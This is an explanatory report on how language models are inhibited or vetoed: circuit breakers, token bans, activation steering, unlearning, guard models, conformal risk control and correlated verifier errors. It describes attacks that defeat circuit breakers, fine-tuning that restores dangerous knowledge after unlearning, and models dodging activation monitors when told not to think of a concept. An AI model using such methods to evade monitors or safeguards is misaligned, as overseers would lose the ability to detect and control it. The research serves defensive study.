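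Unlike refusal training, this loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead. A disrupted reply may be nonsense, which is enough to stop dangerous instructions but is a poor response to a harmless request. The second part of the loss protects harmless text only as far as the training examples represent it, so harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are the most likely to be disrupted.

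In a later comparison by Sel and colleagues, circuit breakers protected models less well than trained retraction did. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler attacked models protected by circuit breakers, adjusting the numbers that represent the input tokens instead of the tokens themselves. With a few changes to an existing attack, they succeeded every time. An attacker needs the model's weights to do this, so the result matters most for models that anyone can download.

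### Banning a sequence of tokens

The simplest way to suppress particular words is to change the logits just before the model picks a token. This requires only a list of what to ban, without further training or interpreting the network's activations.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) applied this to agents that repeat failed tool calls. An agent's software normally adds the failed call and the error message to the text the model reads next. Gumaan found that this made six small models more likely to repeat the call. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it. Most of the increase came from the call's presence in the text. Rewriting the error message or adding an instruction not to repeat failed calls made almost no difference.

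The ban prevents the model from repeating the exact failed call. For a call made of the tokens s₁, s₂, …, sₖ, the software checks at each step whether the latest k − 1 tokens match s₁ to sₖ₋₁. If they do, it sets the logit of sₖ to minus infinity, which gives that token a probability of zero.

Banning the first token would be much too broad. Suppose an agent tries to create a calendar event for "tomorrow", and the call fails because the tool needs a date such as 2026-10-12. The corrected call begins with the same tokens, so banning the first one would block it too. Banning only the last token blocks the failed call and still allows the corrected one.

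The disadvantage is that the ban acts late. By then the model may have written all but the end of the failed call, and because the software doesn't delete that text, the model can only finish the call differently.

Gumaan tested the ban on 24 office tasks with an agent based on a model of half a billion weights:

| What happens after a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
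|---|---|---|
| The call and its error message stay in the record | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| A short description of the failure replaces the call | 16% | 33% |
| The software deletes the failed call from the record | 80% | 33% |
| The call stays in the record, and the software bans it | 8% | 42% |
| A description replaces the call, and the software bans it | 7% | 33% |

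The ban cut exact repeats from 31% to 8% without raising the number of tasks solved. The repeat rate was no higher when Gumaan ignored differences such as the order of the arguments, so the agent wasn't rewording the same call. The remaining repeats were malformed calls. Stopping a wrong action freed some of the agent's limited steps, but the model still had to find the right one. In 18% of its actions, it wrote prose where the tool needed a call.

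Deleting the failed call made repeats more common, much as a model may write a passage again after software deletes it from the context. The instruction not to repeat calls raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14, but its effect on repeats could have been chance, so it seems to have helped in some other way. With one small model and 24 tasks, the differences in success are only suggestive.

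### Three ways to play Taboo

An exact sequence is easy to ban when the software can identify which call failed. It is harder to ban an idea that a model can express in many ways. The party game Taboo is a simple form of this problem, because a player has to describe a word without using several closely related ones.

Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two models describe the words on 194 Italian Taboo cards. They compared four ways of enforcing the rules:

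- The prompt listed the forbidden words and told the model to avoid them and any words with the same root.
- Before the model began, the software banned every token that matched the beginning of a forbidden word or its stem.
- The software let the model write freely but checked each completed word. If the word was forbidden, the software went back to its first token and blocked that token there.
- The researchers changed the model's activations to suppress the concepts behind the forbidden words, without mentioning those words in the prompt.

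The last method used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features. For each forbidden word, the researchers found the feature that responded most strongly to it. As the model wrote, they pushed its activations at one late layer away from the average direction of these features.

A description passed if it contained neither a forbidden word, nor a related form, nor the target word itself:

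| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Tokens banned in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Words checked as they appear | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Changed activations | 55.7% | – | – |

For Gemma and for gpt-oss without reasoning, bans worked better than instructions. With reasoning, gpt-oss followed the instruction so well that bans did worse. Most of the remaining failures under the bans came from the model writing the target word, which wasn't on the list of forbidden words. When the software blocked the obvious clues, the model sometimes wrote the target word instead, which made the description useless. Without reasoning, gpt-oss gave the target away in 17.5% of its descriptions under either ban, compared with 3.1% when it had only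 the instruction.

Banning tokens in advance also caused many false vetoes. One card's forbidden phrase contained the Italian words for "for" and "the", so the software banned 2,171 tokens, including common words and unrelated ones that started the same way. Checking completed words avoids this but takes more computation, because the software sometimes has to backtrack.

Changing the activations was the least reliable method. It raised the pass rate from 34.0% to 55.7%, but 31.4% of descriptions still contained a forbidden word exactly as it appeared on the card. Of the descriptions that people read, 45% switched into another language, usually English, French or Spanish. The 55.7% pass rate may be too high, because the check looked for Italian words and a forbidden idea expressed in English could pass. However, this method was at a disadvantage in the comparison because the model wasn't told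 to avoid the words.

A Taboo description also has to help someone guess the target. People guessed correctly from 38% of descriptions written under bans, 31% of those written with changed activations and 23% of those written from instructions alone. Candussio and colleagues suggest that instructions make a model too cautious, while bans force it to find a more precise paraphrase. This part of the study used about 160 descriptions, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

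### Instructions not to think about something

In Taboo, the model only has to keep certain words out of its text. Lindsey tested a more demanding instruction, not to represent a concept at all. Claude models copied a given sentence after being told either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Since the written sentence was the same in both cases, any difference had to be in the activations.

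Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations associated with each word, then measured how closely the model's activations matched it during the copying. All the models represented the word less strongly when told not to think about it. In most of them, though, the match was still closer than for unrelated words. Mentioning a word to forbid it therefore still partly activated its representation, much as people told not to think of a white bear find it hard not to.

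Statements such as "There is no such thing as aquariums" had a much weaker effect than a direct instruction, or no effect, so the instruction did more than add a negative word to the prompt.

*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026) reports a similar test on 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion weights. The test compared instructions to think, or not to think, about a concept such as bread with a prompt that didn't mention the concept. Instructions to think about it raised its representation by as much as 16 standard deviations, a measure of how much the signal normally varied between sentences. Instructions not to think about it lowered the representation by at most 1.45 standard deviations, and in nearly every model by less than 0.6 or not at all.

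Most models therefore brought the concept back to about its usual level but rarely far below it. That level may already be near its minimum, because copying a sentence about a bus doesn't require a model to represent bread.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a trace remains, but they measured different things. Lindsey used the cosine, which depends only on the direction of the activations. Kowalski and colleagues also took their size into account:

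projection = size of the activations × cosine with the concept's direction

If a model's activations have a size of 100 and a cosine of 0.10 with the direction for bread when there is no instruction, their projection onto that direction is 10. If an instruction not to think about bread changes the size to 80 and the cosine to 0.12, the projection falls to 9.6. The activations now point more towards bread, but the total signal is slightly weaker. Kowalski and colleagues found this pattern in the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, where the cosine stayed above its usual level while the activations shrank. The model therefore appears to have complied if compliance is measured by projection, but not if it is measured by cosine.

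Whether the representation lasts until the final layer matters more for the model's output. Lindsey found that in newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the representation returned to its usual level by that layer, so it had almost no effect on what the model wrote. In the older Claude 3 models, it was still present at the final layer. Anthropic similarly describes internal patterns in Claude, each linked to a word, that can become active without Claude writing that word.

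This kind of control covers only some of what happens in the network. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), models read sentences labelled by the activations they produced along a chosen direction, then wrote new sentences to match a given label. The models shifted their activations most along a direction related to moral judgment, and much less along directions that accounted for little of the normal variation in activations. Lindsey cautions that the examples also showed the models what kind of text to write, so the changes in activation may have been a by-product of writing it.

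None of the 25 models in Kowalski and colleagues' study could confine a concept to a particular layer on request, but their coarse control was enough to affect monitoring. Several kinds of monitor that read activations usually detected a concept when the model was told to think about it, but mostly missed it when the model was told not to.

### Suppressing an ability or removing it

A model that stops producing certain text may have lost the ability to produce it, or part of the model may be suppressing that ability. One test is to disable the suppressing part and see whether the behaviour returns. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the suppressing head's output with an average in the fully trained 160-million-weight model, the model favoured the repeated name in 22% of sentences. The tendency to repeat the name had survived training, and the head had been suppressing it.

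Token bans are the clearest case of suppression because they don't change the network's weights. As soon as the software lifts a ban, the model can write the same words as before. Bans are therefore useful when a rule should apply to only some users, but they offer no protection once someone can run the model without that software.

Training that changes the weights is harder to classify. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Jakub Łucki and colleagues examined RMU, a method closely related to circuit breakers. RMU is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. It pushes activations on dangerous text towards a random direction and keeps activations on other text close to unchanged. Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the dangerous abilities by fine-tuning the model on ten unrelated examples. Those examples could not have taught the model the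 dangerous knowledge, so that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

A failed attempt like this is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because different examples or a change to different activations might still bring it back.

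## How far a veto can be trusted

Lowering the threshold at which a second stage vetoes an answer blocks more bad answers but also more good ones, so the developer has to decide how many good answers it is worth losing to block one more bad one.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a second stage ranks 1,000 answers, of which 100 are bad, by how likely each is to be bad. Of the 40 answers at the top of the ranking, 32 are bad. So are 40 of the next 100, 16 of the next 160 and 12 of the last 700. If each false veto costs 1, the total cost depends on how far down the ranking the vetoes go and how much a missed veto costs:

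| Answers vetoed | False vetoes | Missed vetoes | Total cost if a missed veto costs 4 | Total cost if a missed veto costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Top 40 | 8 | 68 | 280 | 1,368 |
| Top 140 | 68 | 28 | 180 | 628 |
| Top 300 | 212 | 12 | 260 | 452 |
| All 1,000 | 900 | 0 | 900 | 900 |

Vetoing 140 answers gives the lowest loss when a missed veto counts as a loss of 4, and vetoing 300 gives the lowest when it counts as 20. The expected-loss rule that explains Fable 5's safety margin gives the same result. If an answer has probability p of being bad, a false veto has loss F and a missed veto has loss M, then releasing the answer has an expected loss of p × M and suppressing it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, so suppressing is better when p exceeds F ÷ (F + M).

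With F at 1 and M at 4, the threshold is 20%, so the second group (40% bad) is worth vetoing but the third (10% bad) is not. Raising M to 20 lowers the threshold to 4.8%, which makes the third group worth vetoing too.

C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. In his version, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, the penalty is 1 for an error and c for declining, whether or not the answer would have been right. The classifier should then decline when its chance of error exceeds c. Penalizing a veto only when it blocks a right answer makes little difference to this threshold if the penalty for a missed veto is much larger. If it is 20 times the penalty for a false veto, the threshold is 4.8% instead of 5%.

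*Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) notes that rejecting more answers reduces errors, but with diminishing returns. In the example above, the first 40 vetoes catch 32 bad answers, while going from 140 to 300 vetoes catches only 16 more.

The rule needs accurate probabilities, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody has exact ones in practice. Language models' own confidence is a poor substitute. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six open models on tasks such as finding names in text and answering factual questions. The models' average confidence ranged from 74% to 97% and their error rates from 3% to 80%, and they were most overconfident where they were most often wrong. The estimates don't have to be accurate everywhere, though. If the threshold is 20%, the decision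 is the same whether an answer's estimated chance of being bad is 4% or 12%.

The threshold also has little effect unless the scores are spread out. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compares a small guard model that labels text in a single pass with a much larger one that reasons first. Under a strict limit on false vetoes, the small model caught far more of the harmful text. The larger model's scores bunched at the extremes, which left few useful places to put a threshold.

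Sometimes a developer can measure how much a veto helps or harms instead of assigning those values. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) considers a monitor that flags steps in a model's reasoning by inserting a low-confidence tag. The tag can lead the model to fix a faulty step or abandon a sound one. Suppose it raises accuracy by 20 points after faulty steps and lowers it by 5 points after sound ones. Flagging then improves overall accuracy only if more than 5 ÷ (5 + 20), or 20%, of the flagged steps are faulty. The actual break-even values varied considerably between models, so a monitor that helps one model could harm another.

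### When bad answers are rare

Suppose that 1 answer in 10,000 is bad, and that a second stage vetoes 95% of bad answers and 0.1% of good ones. In a million answers, the second stage would veto 95 of the 100 bad ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 good ones. Only about 9% of its roughly 1,095 vetoes would be right.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns predictions of violent crime, analyses this problem for any yes-or-no classifier. In the terms used here, the relation is

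odds that a veto is right = odds that an answer is bad × (share of bad answers vetoed ÷ share of good answers vetoed)

The ratio in brackets is 950 in the example, but it would have to be 9,999 for half of the vetoes to be right. Catching every bad answer would raise it only to 1,000, so the false veto rate would have to fall from 0.1% to less than 0.01%.

*HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models that look for false academic citations, shows the effect in practice. If 2% of citations are false, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct. By the formula above, the model is only about twice as likely to flag a false citation as a genuine one. Even the best tool raised four or five false alarms for every correct flag when 1% to 2% of citations were false.

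A veto that is usually wrong may still be worth having. In the example with a million answers, the second stage rejects about 1,000 good answers to stop 95 bad ones. That is better than no veto if a bad answer does more than 10.5 times as much harm as losing a good one.

A second check can also release many of the good answers that the first check vetoed. Suppose that, as in Anthropic's cascade, it runs only on the answers the first check flags, here 1,095, or about 0.1% of all answers. If it upholds the veto on 95% of the bad answers and releases 90% of the good ones, about 90 correct vetoes and 100 false ones remain, so 47% of vetoes are now correct.

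*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes the alternative, which is to veto an answer if either check flags it. The second check then has to run on every answer the first one released, which is 99.9% of all answers. This catches more bad answers, but how many more depends on whether the two checks miss the same ones.

### Why adding checks helps less than it seems

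Suppose two checks each miss 10% of bad answers. If their misses are independent, only 10% of 10%, or 1%, of bad answers pass both. If they miss exactly the same answers, 10% pass both and the second check adds nothing. For cases in between, let m be the share that each check misses and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they are identical:

share that passes both = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

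With a correlation of 0.3, the share is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7%, nearly four times what independence would predict.

The gap widens with more checks. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculated what happens when half of the first answers are right, each check misses 30% of the wrong ones, and the correlation is 0.3. The system releases an answer only if every check accepts it:

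| Number of checks | Released answers that are right, if misses are independent | Released answers that are right, with correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

With five checks, assuming independence would underestimate the error rate by a factor of about 20, because the errors left after several checks are mostly ones that this kind of check tends to miss. They therefore get harder to catch with each check.

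If some errors get past every check, adding more checks can raise the accuracy of the released answers only up to a limit. Suppose 80% of first answers are right, and 5% of the wrong ones get past every check. Those errors make up 1% of all first answers, so at most 80 out of every 81 released answers, or 98.8%, can be right.

Han's model also covers false vetoes, which accumulate as checks are added. Adding more checks, even good ones, can eventually do harm if fewer right answers than wrong ones nearly always pass. All of these results come from theory and simulated data, so they show how much correlation could matter but not how large it is in real systems.

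### How far models' errors coincide

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the recent measurements, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

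A model that vetoes another's answers by checking them against its own will accept a wrong answer that they share. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, the marks overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the model used for marking.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent evidence a panel provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgment as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. For k judges with an average correlation of φ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

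k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

This panel of nine models is equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the 1,000 items, and when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The majority vote scored 72.0%, and the best single model scored 71.8%.

Some items were ambiguous, which could make the models err together without sharing a flaw. To check this, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation between the models' errors fell to 0.060, so difficulty, at least as measured by human disagreement, explains little of the overlap.

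Two other studies also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten open models was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and found that using different model families, prompts or training runs did not remove the shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

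These studies mostly concern models answering or judging questions, not trained second stages. More direct evidence comes from *Verification Mirage* (2026), in which models checked answers to questions about medical images. The models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even without being told who had written it. This held after the researchers accounted for some models being more lenient and some errors being harder to spot.

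Zhou and colleagues also explain why verifiers catch fewer of the errors that stronger models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easy for a verifier to spot. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. A verifier that works well today may therefore miss a larger share of errors when the model it checks improves.

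Choosing checks that differ from each other can reduce the overlap in their failures. Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts together. The more patterns two models' answers share, the smaller the compressed file. On ten separate benchmarks, a measure of shared failure, on which 0 means no more than chance, was 0.167 for the most similar fifth or so of pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. That is 48% lower but still a good deal of overlap. Using a different source of evidence may help more than using another model that reads the same text, as Cunningham and colleagues found when they combined a probe with a text classifier.

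### What a guarantee covers

Developers can sometimes put a statistical bound on the errors that a second stage lets through. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk as the average loss among those answers, which is the error rate if each error counts as 1. A stricter second stage can lower the risk, but the system then answers fewer questions.

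The methods that bound this risk belong to a family called conformal methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a simple version:

1. Developers collect a calibration set, which consists of answers already known to be right or wrong.
2. For each possible threshold, they calculate the error rate among the answers it would release.
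3. They add a margin for chance to get an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. They choose the threshold that releases the most answers while keeping the bound below their target.

Kotte gives the simplest margin as √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n), where n is the number of calibration answers released and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose a threshold releases 1,000 answers, 6% of them wrong, and δ is 10%. The margin is 3.9 points, so the bound on the error rate is 9.9% and the threshold meets a target of 10%. With 200 released answers and the same error rate, the bound would be 14.7% and the threshold would fail. Testing more thresholds also raises the chance that one passes by luck. Kotte limits this by starting with the strictest threshold and loosening it until it fails.

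*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that some conformal methods produce a set of candidate answers that probably includes an acceptable one, rather than bounding the error rate of single answers. A set of five candidates may meet that guarantee without identifying which one to release.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as an error. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a study of systems that write database queries, the certified risk depended on how the researchers labelled the answers. For example, a wrong query can return the right rows by coincidence, and a test that compares only the rows will count it as correct.

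Even a perfect gate may have to suppress many answers. If 24 of 100 answers are wrong and the target is 10%, suppressing 14 of the wrong ones isn't enough, because 10 errors among the remaining 86 answers is 11.6%. With a base error rate of μ and a target of α, the smallest share that a gate must suppress is

(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

A gate that vetoed only wrong answers would need to suppress at least 15.6% of all answers to cut a base error rate of 24% to 10% among the answers that remain. A 72-billion-parameter model had that base error rate at finding names in news text. For a 3-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 42%, the gate would need to suppress at least 35.6%. Real gates need to suppress more, because they also veto some right answers.

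Kotte tested these methods on 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error target. At strict targets, the simple margin certified a threshold in 51 cases, and the best of three ways to calculate the margin did so in 80 (11%). Most of the failures reflect the models' high error rates. On the two question-answering datasets, for instance, the models were wrong so often that even a perfect gate with a 10% target would have had to suppress 57.8% of answers on average.

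The most important condition is that future cases resemble the calibration set. Formally, old and new cases should be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. Kotte also used thresholds calibrated on one dataset to release answers on another, in cases where the base error rate was above the target. The released answers exceeded the target error rate in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each answer didn't fix this. A monitor given feedback on whether each answer was right avoided false assurance, but only because it certified none of the 16 transfers. Systems in ordinary use rarely get such complete feedback.

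### How many test cases a claim needs

A second stage can miss nothing in a test and still have a miss rate above zero. If the true miss rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent bad cases would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3,000, so a developer needs about 3,000 bad cases without a miss to claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 0.1%. Claiming a rate below 1% requires about 300 cases, and a rate below 0.01% about 30,000. If the test includes a single miss, the requirement for 0.1% rises to about 4,700.

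In the Chrome test, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, so by this standard their true miss rate could be as high as about 1.9%. That figure assumes the attempts were independent, which they may not have been, because the same model made all of them against the same kind of software.

The rate of false vetoes needs a cautious estimate. *SITO* (2026) tests a commercial service that flags harmful text, and estimates how many flags would be right if 1%, 5% or 10% of texts were harmful. To be cautious, it uses the lowest catch rate and the highest false-flag rate that are plausible given the test results. Suppose a service catches 90% of harmful texts and, in a test, flags none of 300 harmless ones. Its false-flag rate could still be 1%. If 1% of texts are harmful, more than half of its flags could be wrong.

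If only 1 answer in 10,000 is bad, developers would have to label about 30 million ordinary answers to collect 3,000 bad ones for a test. They usually write or generate bad cases instead, so the measured miss rate applies to cases like those and not necessarily to the ones users produce. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for inputs that the veto misses and can then reuse them, so a miss rate of 0.1% on a fixed test doesn't guarantee that an attacker will fail 99.9% of the time.

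### What the designs cost

The table below compares the main designs using results from the earlier sections. The figures come from different models and tasks, so they show the kind of drawback each design has but can't be used to rank them. The figures for lost answers are the least complete, because several studies report only the net change in accuracy or the drop in harmful replies.

| Design | Extra computing | Delay | Good answers lost |
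|---|---|---|---|
| Gate before a slow model (He and Feng) | Average output rises from 5 to 519 tokens | 8.2% of questions wait for the slow model | About 60 of 2,395 right answers become wrong |
| Corrector for arithmetic (Welleck and colleagues) | A second model writes another answer | The user waits for both answers | About a third of right answers become wrong |
| Reflection (Kang and colleagues) | 17% to 48% of all tokens | The user waits while the model writes them | Fewer than 10% of reflections change the answer, for better or worse |
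| Reset token (Zhang and colleagues) | About 12% less usable output on harmful prompts | About one second on harmful prompts | Some needless resets on harmful prompts, almost no resets on ordinary ones |
| Partial retraction (Sel and colleagues) | The withdrawn passage, two command tokens and the new text | Two seconds to hide up to 100 tokens, at 50 tokens per second | Not reported |
| Streaming probe and classifier (Cunningham and colleagues) | About 0.8% of the protected model's computing, by estimate | Not reported | At most 0.05% of requests |
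| Same design with a wide safety margin (Fable 5) | Not reported | A flagged request restarts or continues on another model | Fewer than 5% of sessions affected, often with an answer from the other model |
| Ban on a failed tool call (Gumaan) | A comparison with stored calls at each token | Almost none | Only exact repeats of the failed call |

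## Whether learned inhibition carries over to new inputs

Most of the error rates given so far come from test cases much like the training cases. IDPR's controller even received a label naming the source of each problem. The statistical guarantees hold only if new cases resemble the calibration set, and users' requests often differ from it.

An input can be new in several ways. For a guard model trained on English chat requests from one collection, the easiest test uses other requests from that collection. A harder test uses a second collection, written and labelled by different people. Developers can also test the model on a topic they left out of training, another language, or a new format, such as a record of an agent's actions.

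The underlying model can change too. That has little effect on a second stage that works only on text, such as Aligner, but developers have to train a new probe for each new model.

### Guard models on other datasets

Two related guard models show the effect of changing only the dataset. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained LEG, a small network that labels a request as safe or unsafe and marks the words that make it unsafe. Its largest version has 304 million weights.

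*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-Guard, which uses an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. LR-Guard adds 32 trained tokens after each request, in three groups for the most plausible harmless reading, the most plausible harmful reading, and a comparison of the two. Training pushes the activations at these tokens towards those of a teacher model, ARBITER, which writes out all three steps.

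Both teams trained a separate guard on each of three collections of requests and tested every guard on all three. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of vetoes that fall on harmful requests) with recall (the share of harmful requests that the guard vetoes):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Trained on | Guard | F1 on AEGIS2.0 | F1 on WildGuardMix | F1 on ToxicChat |
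|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | LEG | 87.5% | 79.0% | 70.0% |
| | LR-Guard | 88.0% | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| WildGuardMix | LEG | 81.6% | 87.7% | 61.7% |
| | LR-Guard | 82.3% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| ToxicChat | LEG | 78.0% | 67.5% | 78.6% |
| | LR-Guard | 79.4% | 73.8% | 83.7% |

On average, LEG scored 84.6% on the dataset it had trained on and 73.0% on the others. LR-Guard scored 86.9% and 76.3%. ARBITER, which writes out its reasoning, also averaged about 76.3% on unfamiliar datasets, so writing out the reasoning gave no overall advantage there. LR-Guard was 19 times faster than ARBITER when judging one request at a time.

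F1 can mislead when the datasets contain different shares of harmful requests. By calculation, about 54% of the AEGIS2.0 test requests are harmful, compared with about 7% in ToxicChat, which consists of real users' messages to a chatbot. The same rate of false vetoes therefore lowers precision much more on ToxicChat, so the two error rates are more informative. These come from one of LR-Guard's three training runs:

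| Trained on | AEGIS2.0: missed / false vetoes | WildGuardMix: missed / false vetoes | ToxicChat: missed / false vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 9.7% / 16.5% | 12.1% / 17.9% | 13.8% / 4.4% |
| WildGuardMix | 6.0% / 40.1% | 13.4% / 6.1% | 9.4% / 5.3% |
| ToxicChat | 27.8% / 12.4% | 37.4% / 6.6% | 14.6% / 1.4% |

The guard trained on AEGIS2.0 missed a slightly larger share of harmful requests on ToxicChat than on its own dataset, but wrongly vetoed a far smaller share of harmless ones. Its F1 still fell from 88% to about 70%, because harmful requests are rarer in ToxicChat. If they were as common there as in AEGIS2.0, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 91%.

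The guard trained on ToxicChat mostly fails by missing harmful requests, and misses more than a third of those in WildGuardMix. The guard trained on WildGuardMix instead vetoes too many harmless requests when it is tested on AEGIS2.0. Its F1 there is only about seven points lower than on its own dataset, but its false veto rate rises from 6% to 40%.

Part of this may be disagreement between the people who labelled the datasets. A guard that perfectly applies one group's rules will still make "errors" under another group's. On AEGIS2.0, the WildGuardMix guard missed fewer harmful requests but made more false vetoes, as expected if its threshold were too low for the new dataset.

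The unfamiliar datasets sometimes overlapped with the training data. Islam and Surdeanu matched each test request with the most similar training request, scoring similarity as the number of words the two shared divided by the number of distinct words across both. Most scores were low, but about 10% of the AEGIS2.0 test requests had a near copy in WildGuardMix, with a similarity of at least 0.9.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports a sharper drop. A leading guard model was right on 85.3% of the full test set but only 33.8% of the prompts that didn't come from public datasets.

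Islam and Surdeanu tested LEG on new topics by removing all examples of four kinds of harm from WildGuardMix and training the 86-million-weight version on the rest. Its F1 stayed about the same on violence, fraud and misinformation but fell from 87.3% to 62.2% on copyright violations. If the copyright part of the test contains only harmful requests, these scores match LEG correctly vetoing 14 of 31 requests, down from 24.

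The topics that the inhibition carried over to may not have been very new. For example, WildGuardMix has two categories for misinformation, and the researchers removed only one. The dataset has no category that closely related to copyright.

### From chat to agent records

A guard can miss a harm it would otherwise catch when the format changes. For example, a leak of protected data might begin with an outright request in a chat, but appear in an agent's record as one tool call among many ordinary ones. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on ATBench, a collection of long agent records, and on two benchmarks where the guard also receives a written policy and must decide whether someone has broken it.

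| Guard | Main training | F1 on ATBench | F1 on PolicyGuardBench | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Prompts and replies | 9.8% | 4.3% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | Prompts and replies | 8.3% | 8.0% | 70.4% |
| AgentDoG-4B | Agent records | 71.1% | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| PolicyGuard-4B | Policy violations | 7.1% | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| DynaGuard-4B | Policies written by users | 60.5% | 59.3% | 75.5% |
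| GPT-5.2 | General use | 66.5% | 81.8% | 76.9% |
| UniGuard-0.6B | Five formats | 66.4% | 64.8% | 74.9% |

Qwen3Guard-0.6B scored between 75% and 85% on four collections of ordinary prompts but 9.8% on agent records, which suggests that it missed nearly all the unsafe ones. The larger version did no better.

Pham and colleagues fine-tuned this small guard on 1,000 cases from public datasets. They presented the cases in up to five formats: a prompt, a reply, a conversation, an agent's record and a record of several agents working together. Besides learning the labels, the guard learned to give different versions of the same case similar internal representations. For a version i and a matching version p, the loss for this part is

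loss = −log(exp(similarity of i and p ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(similarity of i and a ÷ τ) over the versions a compared with i)

The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose training compares a chat request with an agent's record of the same case and with two unrelated cases. If all three similarities are 0, the loss is 1.10. If the similarity to the matching record, divided by τ, rises to 2 and the others stay at 0, the loss falls to 0.24.

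Average F1 over the three benchmarks rose from 23.6% to 68.7%. Most of the gain came from training on several formats, which reached 55.7% with the labels alone. Adding the loss for matching versions raised this to 69.2%. With either kind of training, scores on ordinary prompts and replies were a poor guide to these results. The finished guard stayed within about one point of the original on each of those tests.

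ATBench's format was "unseen" only in that its agent records were written differently from those in the training data. Pham and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the guard will work with new kinds of harm or new tools. Their training records were also synthetic, and real ones may be messier.

The F1 scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline. If half of a test's cases are unsafe, a guard that flags every case scores 66.7%, so a guard that scores 66.4% could be making many false vetoes.

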